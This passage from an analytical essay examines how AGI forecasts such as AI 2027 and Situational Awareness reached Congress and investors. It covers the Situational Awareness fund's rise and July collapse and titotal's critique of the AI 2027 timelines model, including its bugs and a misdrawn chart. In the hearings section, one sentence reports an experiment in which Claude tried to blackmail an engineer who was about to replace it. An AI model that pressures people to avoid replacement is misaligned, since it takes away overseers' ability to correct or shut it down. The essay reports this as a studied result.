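Beall was more careful about dates. He said that nobody knew when AGI might arrive, and referred to a "San Francisco consensus" that it could come before anyone was ready. His main point was that the United States is in two races with China. One is an ordinary contest for commercial and military advantage, and the other is the race to superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time. In his written statement, which the U.S. House of Representatives published, he went further than he did aloud, writing that the second race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the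 two countries might need a treaty. He was making the argument of *AI 2027*'s race ending to a congressional committee, without using the scenario or its date.

Several members' questions reflected parts of the same argument. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said he understood that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, and asked where the red line was. Beall said it was the point where an AGI-level system can build its own successors. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of its AI and create an independent actor. Neither member said where the idea came from. Automated AI research drives the plot of *AI 2027*, but *Situational Awareness* had made the same argument a year earlier, and researchers had worried about AI that improves itself long before that, so the questions are not good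 evidence of the scenario's influence.

Members who explained their alarm gave other kinds of reasons. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Clark assured him that companies study such behaviour and publish the results. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. An experiment that had already produced a striking result was easier to ask about than a probability distribution.

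In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), the account published by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, also mentions neither AI 2027 nor Situational Awareness. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Many members were worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had recently restricted to selected customers because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Beall attended again, and according to that account, this time he warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security.

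### The Manhattan Project

*Situational Awareness* found admirers in political circles sooner. In September 2024 Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, recommended it on X as an excellent and important read. Unlike Vance, she repeated its forecast of AGI by 2027 and superintelligence shortly afterwards, but she left out the orders of magnitude behind it. She held no office at the time, and her endorsement is evidence of the essay's reach and of some trust in it, but not of any decision based on it.

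Two months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its annual report that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The proposal closely resembled the government AGI project in Aschenbrenner's essay, but it contained no forecast date and did not depend on his trend lines.

Situational Awareness plausibly influenced the commission's proposal, given the resemblance, the timing and how much the essay was discussed in Washington. But American politicians have long compared large technical efforts to the Manhattan Project, and a commission focused on competition with China has its own reasons to want to get to AGI first. Similar wording isn't enough to establish a link, though a citation, a draft or a commissioner's recollection could be.

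Speakers at the June 2025 hearing still compared AI to the Manhattan Project, though nobody mentioned Aschenbrenner. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project" and said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI the Manhattan Project of our generation. Clark thought the comparison was partly wrong, because private companies had built the most advanced AI, but partly useful, because the energy and computing power should be in the United States.

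*Fortune* ran Goldman's profile of Leopold Aschenbrenner under a headline crediting him with "outsize influence from Silicon Valley to D.C.", and reported that he was holding private discussions with policymakers who treated him as a kind of prophet. Such meetings are good evidence that he had access, but showing influence would require knowing what some official did differently afterwards.

The dates probably could not have settled much about policy either, even for an official who believed them. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* gave much the same date, but he concluded that the United States had to build superintelligence first and lock down its laboratories, while *AI 2027* came to favour delaying superintelligence. A short timeline makes winning the race more urgent but also makes racing more dangerous, and which concern an official feels more strongly depends mostly on what he thinks of China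 and of the chances of controlling AI. *AI 2027*'s timelines model does not cover China, and only its more speculative supplements touch on controlling AI.

### What investors bought

The people who invested in the fund Aschenbrenner named after his essay stood to lose money if he was wrong, so their backing is stronger evidence of trust than praise from officials, who can praise a forecast without risking any money. Roytburg lists the early backers as Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The trading firm Jane Street joined later, according to Hu Shixin's account for Tencent News, *15岁上哥大，24岁握200亿美金* (2026), whose title translates as "Columbia at 15, $20 billion in hand at 24".

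Hu reports that supporters valued Aschenbrenner's willingness to bet on his own judgment. Hu's own interpretation is that investors believed Aschenbrenner had seen early where AI was heading and therefore knew what to buy. On this account, *Situational Awareness* was useful to them because it translated AI progress into demand for chips, memory, data centres and electricity. Graham Duncan vouched for Aschenbrenner's trading in *Fortune*. Backers may also have wanted Aschenbrenner's connections, since he shared an office with Dwarkesh Patel and hosted happy hours for researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

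If Hu is right, investors took the numbers more seriously than any politician did. The AGI date comes from the essay's first chapter, but the fund was based on later chapters' numbers for how much power and hardware the industry would need. Fortune (2026) described the fund's portfolio in March 2026 as a bet that electricity and computing capacity were the real bottlenecks. Its largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and it had new or larger stakes in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and in the cryptocurrency miner Cipher Mining. An investor could reject the schoolchildren comparison entirely and still want to own all three. Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that some of the essay's claims about gas and power have held up well.

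Aschenbrenner's fund had very high returns at first. It had passed $20 billion by June 2026, with gains of more than 1,000% since launch, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*. Its size is a poor measure of how many people trusted him, because a fund also grows when its investments gain value. Hu reports that it returned 439% after fees in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a fund with $4 billion in January would have had more than $21 billion at the end of June without any new investors.

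Aschenbrenner's fund nearly collapsed in July. It had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, Roytburg writes, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. When AI shares fell, its banks demanded more collateral, its sales to raise cash pushed prices down further, and rivals who had worked out what it owned bet against it. Aschenbrenner sold most of his public holdings to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, at more than 10% below the market price. About $10 billion was left, the latest total reported. Accounts of the fund's peak size range from about $24 billion in Hu's article to $45 billion in Roytburg's.

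The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, both after fees, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Investors who had backed the same forecast of AGI therefore had very different results depending on when they invested. An investment of $100 at the start of January was worth about $539 at the end of June and $189 at the end of September, while $100 invested at the start of July had fallen to $35. On 24 July, less than a week before the sale to Citadel, Aschenbrenner was still telling investors that the fall in prices was a rare opportunity to buy.

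The returns depended on when somebody invested and on AI spending, which could keep growing for years whether AGI arrives in 2027, in 2040 or never. Even if AGI arrives on time, the same investors could be ruined if they had overpaid for their shares or if better algorithms let companies use fewer chips. A fund that borrows heavily may also fail before its investments pay off. Hu notes that the banks were valuing the collateral every day and weren't going to wait several years for a breakthrough in AI.

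The fund's short positions in software companies came closer than the rest of its portfolio to a bet on what AI can do. According to The Free Press, the fund had bet that shares in companies such as Salesforce and Intuit would fall because AI models would soon wipe out their business. But the shares could also fall because investors feared AI, long before any AI could replace the companies' products. In July the short positions did not make up for the fund's losses on everything else.

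Aschenbrenner didn't treat the loss as evidence against his forecast either. He told investors in a letter dated 24 November 2026 that "full-on superintelligence" would arrive in 2028, as Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. The letter runs to more than 160 pages, about as long as the original essay, and predicts that most of today's companies will lose their value along the way. He did become more cautious with the fund, which has stopped borrowing and is hiring a chief risk officer. He promised that it would never again risk its existence, "even if we are totally wrong". He can reasonably keep the date, because neither the loss nor the earlier gains are good evidence about whether the forecast is right.

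It is harder to tell whether his investors still believe it. The fund isn't taking new money for now, so nobody can show renewed confidence by investing. The published results also stop before October, when AI shares fell again shortly after the fund had rebuilt its holdings of them, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*.

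## What an outside check of the AI 2027 timelines model found

The most thorough public check of the code behind *AI 2027* came from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who blogs and posts on the forum LessWrong. None of the politicians, officials or investors who took up the two forecasts is known to have opened that code. Titotal had meant to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, and a video about it drew millions of views. After Lifland looked over a draft for factual errors, titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* on 19 June 2025. The critique is almost as long as the timelines supplement.

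The simulation has only about 300 lines of code. By his own account, titotal is not an expert on AI, but most of his findings concern what the formulas do, which a physicist can check without knowing much about language models. Weeks before titotal's check, Peter Johnson had told Lifland that the result hardly depended on the length of the tasks AI could currently do, and Johnson's objections led to most of the corrections described below.

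### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

The simpler of the model's two methods, time horizon extension, counts the doublings from METR's 15 minutes to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. It converts them into months using a doubling time drawn for that run and one of three curves, in which each doubling takes as long as the one before, 10% less time or 10% more. It then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough. The total is in months of progress at the 2024 pace, which the model converts into a shorter calendar time because AI should help to develop its successors. Finally, it subtracts about a month because companies have better models in-house than the ones they have released.

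With Lifland's median inputs, the coder needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, which is a little over 16 doublings from a 15-minute horizon. Those doublings take 73 months if each takes 4.5 months, but 37 months if the first takes 4.5 months and each one after that is 10% shorter than the last.

Lifland and Jurkovic described the shrinking doublings in words and gave no equation, so titotal derived one. Call the first doubling time T and the fraction by which each doubling shrinks a. The doublings then take T, T(1 − a), T(1 − a)² and so on. This is a geometric series, and even infinitely many of its terms add up to a finite total, T/a. With T at 4.5 months and a at 0.1, the total is 45 months. The time horizon after t months is

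H(t) = H₀ × (1 − at/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

where H₀ is the starting horizon. For the median inputs the exponent is about −6.6. The bracket falls from 1 at the start to 0 at month 45, and a number close to zero raised to a negative power is enormous. The horizon therefore shoots upwards and becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028. Beyond that point the formula gives nonsense. When titotal asked it for the time horizon in 2030, he got a complex number.

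A formula that fails in 2030 can still work in 2027, and titotal accepted that one could defend the formula as a short-term approximation. The program also stops each run once it reaches the required horizon, before the formula breaks down. A more serious problem is that the time until the horizon becomes infinite, T/a, does not depend on the starting horizon, H₀. On this curve it is always 45 months.

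### Fifteen nanoseconds

A Reddit user had demonstrated this by cutting the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which would describe an AI that could do essentially nothing. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

Reducing the horizon that far adds about 36 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, these add more than 13 years, not counting any speed-up from AI research. If each doubling is shorter than the last, then with Lifland's median inputs they add only eight months, raising the total from 37 months to 45. The increase is small because the extra doublings all fit into the short time left before the curve becomes infinite.

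The median moved because fewer than half of the runs used this curve. Lifland gave it 45% and Jurkovic 40%. Those runs stayed in the first few years, more tightly clustered than the others, so the peak stayed there too. The peak falls before December 2028 because many runs drew a doubling time shorter than 4.5 months and because AI research speeds up all of them. The other runs shifted to dates years later. With 45% of runs on the curve, the median falls among the quickest of the rest, which now came in the mid-2030s.

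When Johnson raised the same objection, Lifland at first saw no problem. He pointed out that a median that moves from 2027 to 2035 has clearly responded to the starting horizon. He later changed his mind and agreed that the model behaves unreasonably when the horizon starts very low. His explanation, now in the supplement by Lifland and Jurkovic, is that the 45% probability was a judgment about AI with a 15-minute horizon. Anyone who starts the simulation much lower should also lower that probability, because the arguments for shrinking doublings are weaker for very short tasks.

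The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took much the same view in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He thought playing with a model until it produces something stupid was a great way to fix it, and he agreed that nobody would give superhuman coders a 5.8% chance of arriving in 2025 if current AI could only do 15-nanosecond tasks. But the forecast used 15 minutes, so he thought the fault didn't affect it.

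This defence is right about the nanoseconds, but the model shows the same weakness with a much smaller change. If METR had overestimated the horizon by a factor of two, the true figure would be seven and a half minutes. The coder would then arrive four and a half months later if doubling times were constant, but only about three and a half weeks later if they shrank, using Lifland's inputs. The 15 minutes is the best-measured input in the model, yet it has very little influence on the date in almost half of the runs.

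### Why each doubling should be shorter

The date on this curve depends heavily on a, the 10% by which each doubling is shorter than the last. Lifland's 16 doublings would take about 51 months if a were 5%, and 28 if it were 15%. The April model used exactly 10% in every run on the curve, although it drew most of its other inputs from wide ranges. It also fixed the starting horizon, despite METR's error bars. Mowshowitz agreed with titotal that the model should have treated both as uncertain.

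Lifland's May 2025 revision treated *a* as uncertain, and the median moved by only one month. A range centred near 10% makes some runs earlier and others later, and these shifts mostly cancel out at the median. The value of *a* still matters, but moving the median much would require a reason to think that 10% was too high or too low, or that the doublings do not shrink at all, and the evidence on both points was thin.

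One of Lifland and Jurkovic's arguments that each doubling would take less time than the last was that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after the main part of its training, and Grok 3 after one. They thought this made superexponential growth more likely, but titotal showed that it makes it less likely, and Lifland removed the argument. If the older models existed long before their release dates, the same progress took longer than the published trend suggests, so the recent pace is slower than it looks.

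Another argument for shrinking doubling times was that METR's doubling time had been shorter since 2024. But METR had warned that training models to act as agents might have given a one-time boost, and a single change of pace could equally mean a switch to a faster but steady exponential. Johnson also objected that this argument counts the same acceleration twice. The model already assumes that AI speeds up AI research, which could by itself explain some of the recent acceleration. Lifland replied that the two mechanisms are separate. He is right that both could exist, but a handful of data points isn't enough to tell how much of the speed-up comes from each.

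The remaining argument is that longer projects need few new skills. On this curve, AI takes about a third less time to go from one-month projects to two-month projects than from one-day projects to two-day projects. titotal answered that large language models learn from examples, and that the world contains many more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. Mowshowitz sided with the forecasters on this point. He argued that someone who can reliably sustain an effort for a year has already overcome most of the difficulty of sustaining it for ten, and that people mainly fail to do so because they age and their lives change, which doesn't happen to an AI.

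In a later comment, titotal supported this point with an example from further up the curve. With the median inputs, an AI's horizon would grow from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. He asked what could cause such a jump. Five weeks is too short to add much computing power, data or staff, and the model counts the help from AI researchers separately.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025. They conceded that their thinking on superexponential growth had been underdeveloped in April, but they now believed they should have given it a probability above 45%. Their main reason was that an AI much more capable than people would, by definition, succeed at tasks of any length that people can do, so its time horizon would be infinite. For AI to reach an infinite horizon with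 a finite amount of effective compute, each doubling of the horizon would at some point have to start taking less compute than the one before.

In April Lifland and Jurkovic had mentioned this argument without endorsing it. METR grades an AI on whether it completes tasks, not on whether it beats people, so if everyone fails more often as tasks get longer, an AI's horizon might stay finite however good it became. Much of the disagreement is about what "length" means. Lifland defines a task's length as the time it takes people who succeed at it, so an AI that can do whatever they can do has no upper limit on its horizon. Others define length by how hard the task itself is, for instance how many steps it has. On that definition there will always be a harder task, and an infinite horizon sounds absurd.

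Even on Lifland's definition, the argument shows only that growth must become superexponential eventually. It gives no reason to think that the doublings begin to shrink at 15 minutes, or by 10% each. For that, he relies on the idea that long tasks mostly draw on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another. A reader commenting on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the LessWrong copy of the reply, asked how anyone could know that tasks of more than 12 or 48 hours need nothing new, and in April 2025 nobody could. Lifland and Kokotajlo had already called the choice of curve "fairly arbitrary", though Lifland still found theirs more plausible than titotal's alternative.

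That alternative was a curve titotal made up to show how little could be concluded from METR's 11 data points. It fitted them closely, and so did a superexponential curve of the AI 2027 kind. By 2030 the superexponential curve gives an infinite time horizon, while the alternative gives one of a few months. His best fit for the superexponential curve had a doubling time of 4.6 months, shrinking by 8.4% with each doubling, which is close to what Lifland and Jurkovic had guessed. Their guesses were therefore compatible with METR's data, at least before the simulation applied any further speed-ups.

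In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader recalls trying the simulation and setting the probability of superexponential growth to almost zero because the curve looked suspicious. The reader did not realise how strange the curve was until titotal explained it.

### A missing subtraction

Even the runs labelled exponential accelerate, because every run also includes a speedup from AI helping with AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic expressed this speedup as a multiplier on the pace of algorithmic progress. In a median run, the multiplier starts at about 1.1, meaning AI already makes this work 10% faster. When a superhuman coder arrives, it has reached 8.5 on Lifland's estimate or 5.5 on Jurkovic's. The other half of progress comes from computing power, which gets no such speedup, so the simulation averages the two rates. At Lifland's final multiplier, a calendar month brings nearly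 five months of progress.

To test the model's rule for how AI speeds up research, titotal ran it backwards over years that had already happened. It gave an implausible result, that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated in the supplement that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. Mowshowitz thought titotal was technically correct but wondered how much it mattered, since AI could be of little use to researchers until it passes some threshold and then quickly become very useful. He still agreed that the rule needed reworking, because the model contains no such threshold.

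Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied in June, in a comment under the critique. They said they hadn't had time to look deeply into this section and that the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable. By December they had found a bug. They had meant the simulation to increase only the part of the multiplier that comes from AI, the amount above 1, but the code increased the whole multiplier.

The supplement gives an example for a run that is halfway to a superhuman coder. The AI part of the multiplier should grow exponentially from 0.1 at the start to 7.5 at the end, so halfway through it should be 0.1 × √75, or 0.87, which makes the multiplier 1.87. The code instead applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5, and got 3.06. The same error explains the model's strange results for the past. Going back in time, the multiplier should approach 1, the pace of human researchers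 working alone, but in the code it approaches zero, as though people had made almost no algorithmic progress before AI helped them.

A run with Lifland's median inputs and steady doublings requires about 77 months of progress at the 2024 pace. AI help with research shortens that to roughly 40 calendar months with the bug and roughly 50 without it. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that fixing the bug moved the median across all runs about nine months later.

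They also reported that the corrected model fits past data much better for research speed and for time horizons on the superexponential curve, although the exponential curve now fits worse. They admitted that the better fit was luck, because they hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing it. That test would probably have exposed the bug in April. They reasonably cautioned that the past trend in time horizons is noisy and combines three benchmarks with different properties, so a model shouldn't be judged only on how well it fits that trend.

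### Benchmarks and gaps

When critics attacked the time-horizon method, its authors could answer that they preferred their other method, benchmarks and gaps, where the shape of the curve matters less. But titotal thought this method was in many ways worse, because a more complicated model needs more justification.

The second method begins with the date when AI scores 1.5 on METR's RE-Bench tasks, which Lifland and Jurkovic took to be about the score the best human would get with eight hours per task. They estimated that an AI at this level would have a time horizon of about two and a half hours at an 80% success rate. The simulation then extends the horizon, as in the first method, until the AI can handle well-specified projects that take people a few weeks to a month. Finally, it adds the time needed for everything such projects leave out. The table gives the forecasters' median estimates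 for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests and scores | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Being fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
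| Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Only the first row uses the time-horizon curve. The rest are direct estimates, and they largely explain why FutureSearch's forecast came out years later than the others. FutureSearch expected a shorter wait than Lifland for longer tasks but a longer one for work without ready-made feedback, at 18 months compared with Lifland's 6. Its forecasters noted that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so 3.4 times, which suggests that the agents were relying on feedback they wouldn't have in ordinary research. Lifland argued for a smaller gap because an AI able to complete very long projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. Both arguments are sensible, and no evidence available in 2025 could settle which estimate was better.

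The most awkward finding was that the simulation doesn't use the curve fitted for its first step, forecasting when AI would reach 1.5 on RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to past scores, which put the date in 2026. But when titotal looked in the code, he found no RE-Bench data and no logistic curve. Each forecaster had instead entered a range of dates. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

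At first titotal called this probably the clearest falsehood in the supplement, because he thought it had left out the chosen dates. He then found them in a table in the RE-Bench section, corrected his post and apologised for the word. He still believed that readers would think the curve fed into the simulation. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a copy of the supplement without its later corrections, supports both the apology and the complaint. The ranges appear right after the fitted curve, under a heading that calls them overall forecasts, so nobody had hidden them. The only explanation given for the difference is that the curve probably runs slightly too fast, as METR had reported no new record in early 2025. That could justify moving the dates later, but it can't explain Jurkovic's range, which starts and ends earlier than the fitted one.

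Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed the chosen dates, and he promised to make this clear on the site. He defended using judgment to adjust a calculation, pointing out that this is normal in forecasting. Mowshowitz agreed that the technique was legitimate, though he found Jurkovic's dates unreasonably early.

The fitted curve was partly a guess, because a logistic curve levels off at a ceiling and early data give little indication of where that ceiling is. When titotal let a computer choose the ceiling, the curve levelled off at roughly the score AI had already reached and never got to 1.5. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably rejected that result, since METR's reference solutions score 1.0. They had assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and reported that changing it made little difference. But they had only varied it by about 0.25, and with any ceiling below 1.5 the forecast date would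 never have arrived. The supplement now specifies that the ceiling makes little difference within the range they tried.

The model also connected the RE-Bench benchmark to the time horizons poorly. The forecasters assumed that time horizons would be doubling about every three months by the time AI mastered RE-Bench, down from every 4.5 months in March 2025, partly because growth might be superexponential. The simulation then applied the three-month figure to every run, including the exponential ones, where the doubling time is supposed to stay the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that the parts fitted together badly and that it might be better to drop RE-Bench, which was partly left over from a version of the model they had built before METR published its time horizons.

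### What the corrections did to the forecast

Lifland had already revised the model by the time titotal published. He dated the revision 7 May and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change in it. The biggest change made each further gain in software take more research effort than the last, which moved the median 13 months later in the time-horizon method and eight months later in benchmarks and gaps. Another change let the doublings start to shrink later in a run, with a probability that rises as tasks get longer. This addressed the nanosecond problem directly and added five months to the time-horizon median. Together, the changes moved the median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first method and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second.

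The revision appeared on the AI 2027 site only in June, without an announcement, for which Lifland apologised. This may be why Mowshowitz believed Lifland had made it in response to a draft of titotal's critique.

The bug in the research speed-up accounted for most of titotal's effect on the numbers. After the team fixed it, everything Johnson had raised, and a few smaller problems it had found itself, the time-horizon method's median with Lifland's inputs was November 2029, 27 months later than in April. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. They also removed the faulty argument about release dates, labelled the exponential runs more clearly, and agreed to correct a widely shared chart that did not come from the model.

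In June they had written that the critique wasn't strong enough to change their overall median significantly, or to overturn the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility". Lifland later said the changes might move his median significantly after all. But they stood by the conclusion about 2027, arguing that even someone who was very confident that the doublings do not shrink, but accepted the rest of the revised model, would get more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of that year.

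That conclusion was easier to defend than a date. A 30% chance of something so consequential is serious, and so is a 10% chance. Titotal did not show that superhuman coders would arrive late. He drew six curves through METR's data, each with some argument for it. By the middle of 2027, three of them reach the horizon that Jurkovic required. Two others reach it in 2029 and 2031, and the last never does. He endorsed none of them and declined to offer his own forecast. He objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had taken a narrow slice of the possibilities without enough evidence for it. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked the six curves and wrote that they would have suited their own blog.

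The 30% figure still depends on the rest of the model, including a required horizon that its own forecasters put anywhere from 16 hours to 1,200 years. Two outsiders working from the public code nearly halved the probability within months, which is a good argument for publishing code but also a reason not to treat the corrected figure as much firmer than the original. The replacement model that the AI Futures Project released at the end of December gives even later dates, in significant part because it assumes less help from AI before coding is fully automated.

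The original model's modal year was much more stable than its median. In Lifland's May revision, the mode moved from 2026 to 2027 in the time-horizon method, and from 2027 to a tie between 2027 and 2028 in the benchmarks-and-gaps method. This stability is weak evidence that 2027 was a robust choice, because the peak in the April version of the time-horizon method stayed in 2026 even when the AI was assumed to be able to work for only 15 nanoseconds.

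## The AI 2027 chart that did not come from the model

The corrections to the timelines model mattered mainly to people who knew that AI 2027 had one. Many others knew its coding forecast from a single chart, which the authors published on the AI 2027 site and then shared on social media. On the site, the chart appeared in a box headed "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027". Dots marked the 80% time horizons of past models, and a dotted green curve extended from them, bending upwards until March 2027, when AI would be completing software tasks that take skilled people years. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier.

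The chart's curve did not come from the simulation, though a reader would naturally have assumed that it did. The text in the box began with the timelines forecast, moved on to METR's trend and then introduced the chart as AI's progress in the scenario.

### What was wrong with it

titotal devoted a section of his June 2025 critique to the chart and asked in its heading whether the authors had been "sending out a false graph". Some of the problems were slips. The chart put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes, although METR had measured 15 and the simulation also started from 15. The authors had the correct figure in versions they posted elsewhere, and they corrected the site in July.

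The chart also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two earliest models in METR's data. The authors told titotal that these models' time horizons were too short to be meaningful. He asked why they had plotted GPT-3.5's eight-second horizon but not GPT-3's two-second one. His question was reasonable, especially since the curve fits worse with the early models included. A later version of the chart included both models, but the authors had adjusted the curve, and the chart showed 50% time horizons, which the simulation doesn't forecast.

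The 15% was a bigger problem, because the model used 10%. With Lifland's median inputs, that difference alone makes the superhuman coder arrive about nine months earlier. titotal also searched the published code for the curve and did not find it. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model.

The curve didn't match its caption. As titotal pointed out, the time horizon on the chart took about a year and a half to go from 8 seconds to 16 and about a year to double again, a drop of a third rather than the caption's 15%. Months later, the AI Futures Project found that the code that drew the curve had applied the 15% to each doubling of the time horizon's logarithm instead of each doubling of the time horizon. Doubling a number's logarithm squares the number, so the curve showed a very different kind of growth. The error shortens the first few doublings sharply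 and the later ones much less, which fits what titotal had seen. The faulty curve climbs faster in 2025 than almost any run of the model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but is at about the same level as those runs by the start of 2027.

### How it came about

Lifland explained that he had wanted to show roughly what happens in the story, which moves faster than the team's median forecast. He set a superexponential curve to reach the superhuman coder at about the same time as the story, using a required time horizon close to his own median. The curve left out AI's contribution to AI research, so he compensated by making the doublings shrink faster, which produced the 15% figure.

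This was a sensible shortcut for a sketch. But according to its heading, the box gives a reason to expect a superhuman coder in early 2027, and the curve can't be that reason because Lifland made it arrive then.

Lifland could have taken a curve from the simulation, which produces thousands of runs, by keeping those in which the coder arrives in March 2027 and plotting one from the middle. He had this on his to-do list but ran out of time before the launch, and nobody compared the drawn curve with the model. Kokotajlo said that using a real run would have been annoying and that the 15% curve seemed good enough, given how uncertain everything was. After titotal badgered the team about the chart for a few weeks, Lifland wrote code to make the comparison and agreed that the curve was not representative.

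In December 2025 the AI Futures Project apologised for the bug, but it thought titotal had made too much of the chart. It argued that nothing on the chart attributed the curve to the timelines model, and that most people who saw it on social media would have thought it showed the course of events in AI 2027, as intended. That is a decent defence of the social media posts, but a weaker one for the site, where the box opened with the timelines forecast. The project accepted that readers who knew the model might well have assumed it had produced the curve.

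The team rewrote the text in the box and published a revised chart with the old curve next to actual runs of the model. In the same month, it added to Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines supplement a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

Clear labels might not have prevented the confusion. When the team launched its replacement model, the graphs on the front page used Lifland's numbers. Lifland told Daniel Filan of AXRP that journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo, even though the page named Lifland beside the graphs. The team then switched to showing Kokotajlo's numbers.

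### A hit in spring and a miss by autumn

In spring 2025 the AI Futures Project's blog post *Beyond The Last Horizon* explained the team's use of METR's trend. A few days later, results came out for OpenAI's newest models. Alexander was delighted and wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging And AMA* that the models' time horizons "land on the faster curve we predicted", rather than on METR's slower trend of one doubling every seven months. Kokotajlo posted more cautiously that it was much too early to call, but that the new data seemed consistent with "AI 2027's controversial superexponential prediction".

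The AI Futures Project later conceded that the results were only minor evidence, mostly about how fast time horizons were doubling rather than whether each doubling took less time than the last.

Lifland pointed out that the model's own runs were lower in 2025 than the drawn curve, so the new AI models in the spring results would have appeared slightly above the forecast on a correct chart. He thought this should count as a very slight reason to expect AI even sooner than in the story. The project therefore argued that by using the wrong curve "we understated our case".

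This is right about the evidence, but the chart also helped persuade readers. A dot that lands exactly on a curve looks like a successful prediction, and Alexander presented it as one. A dot above the curve would have been slightly better evidence for fast progress, but it would have looked less impressive.

By August the same curve made the forecast look worse than it was. METR put GPT-5's 80% time horizon at 25 minutes, up from 20 for the best earlier models. In *tdko's Shortform*, the LessWrong user tdko read the chart as predicting a horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times as long, and called GPT-5's result "strong evidence against the superexponential model". Lifland agreed that AI was progressing more slowly than in AI 2027. He apologised for the simplified curve and said it was reasonable to judge the team by it. But he also posted runs from the original model that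 reach a superhuman coder in 2027, which GPT-5's result did not strongly contradict.

A single result could not have settled much. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 8 to 65 minutes, a range of three doublings. The implied growth rate also depends on the start date. In its reply to titotal, the AI Futures Project calculated the doubling time for time horizons between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 15 minutes, and GPT-5, which it put at 26 minutes. Counting from Claude's release in February gives about seven months, which matches the old, slow trend. Counting from 1 April, when the simulation starts, the project got about four months, which matches the fast trend. But it made another error there, taking the time from 1 April to GPT-5's release on 7 August as 3.2 months. The gap is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of a little over five months.

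In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for coding. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350, and considered this on trend. The AI researcher Samuel Albanie plotted the estimate as "a data point for that ai 2027 graph", and it fell between the slower trend and the AI 2027 curve. Mowshowitz, writing in *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, thought the point was closer to the slower trend.

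Mowshowitz also called the AI 2027 line a potential "double-exponential", meaning that the logarithm of the time horizon grows exponentially. A month later, the authors announced that the bug had produced roughly this kind of curve, which they had never intended.

Kokotajlo agreed with Albanie ("Yep!"). He said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In the reply that Mowshowitz quotes, he doesn't mention that the curve misrepresented the model, although Lifland had accepted in June that it did. He may not have thought this worth raising, since he agreed with the verdict. Still, people were by then judging the forecast by the chart, five months after titotal had explained what was wrong with it.

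### How progress can be both behind and on pace

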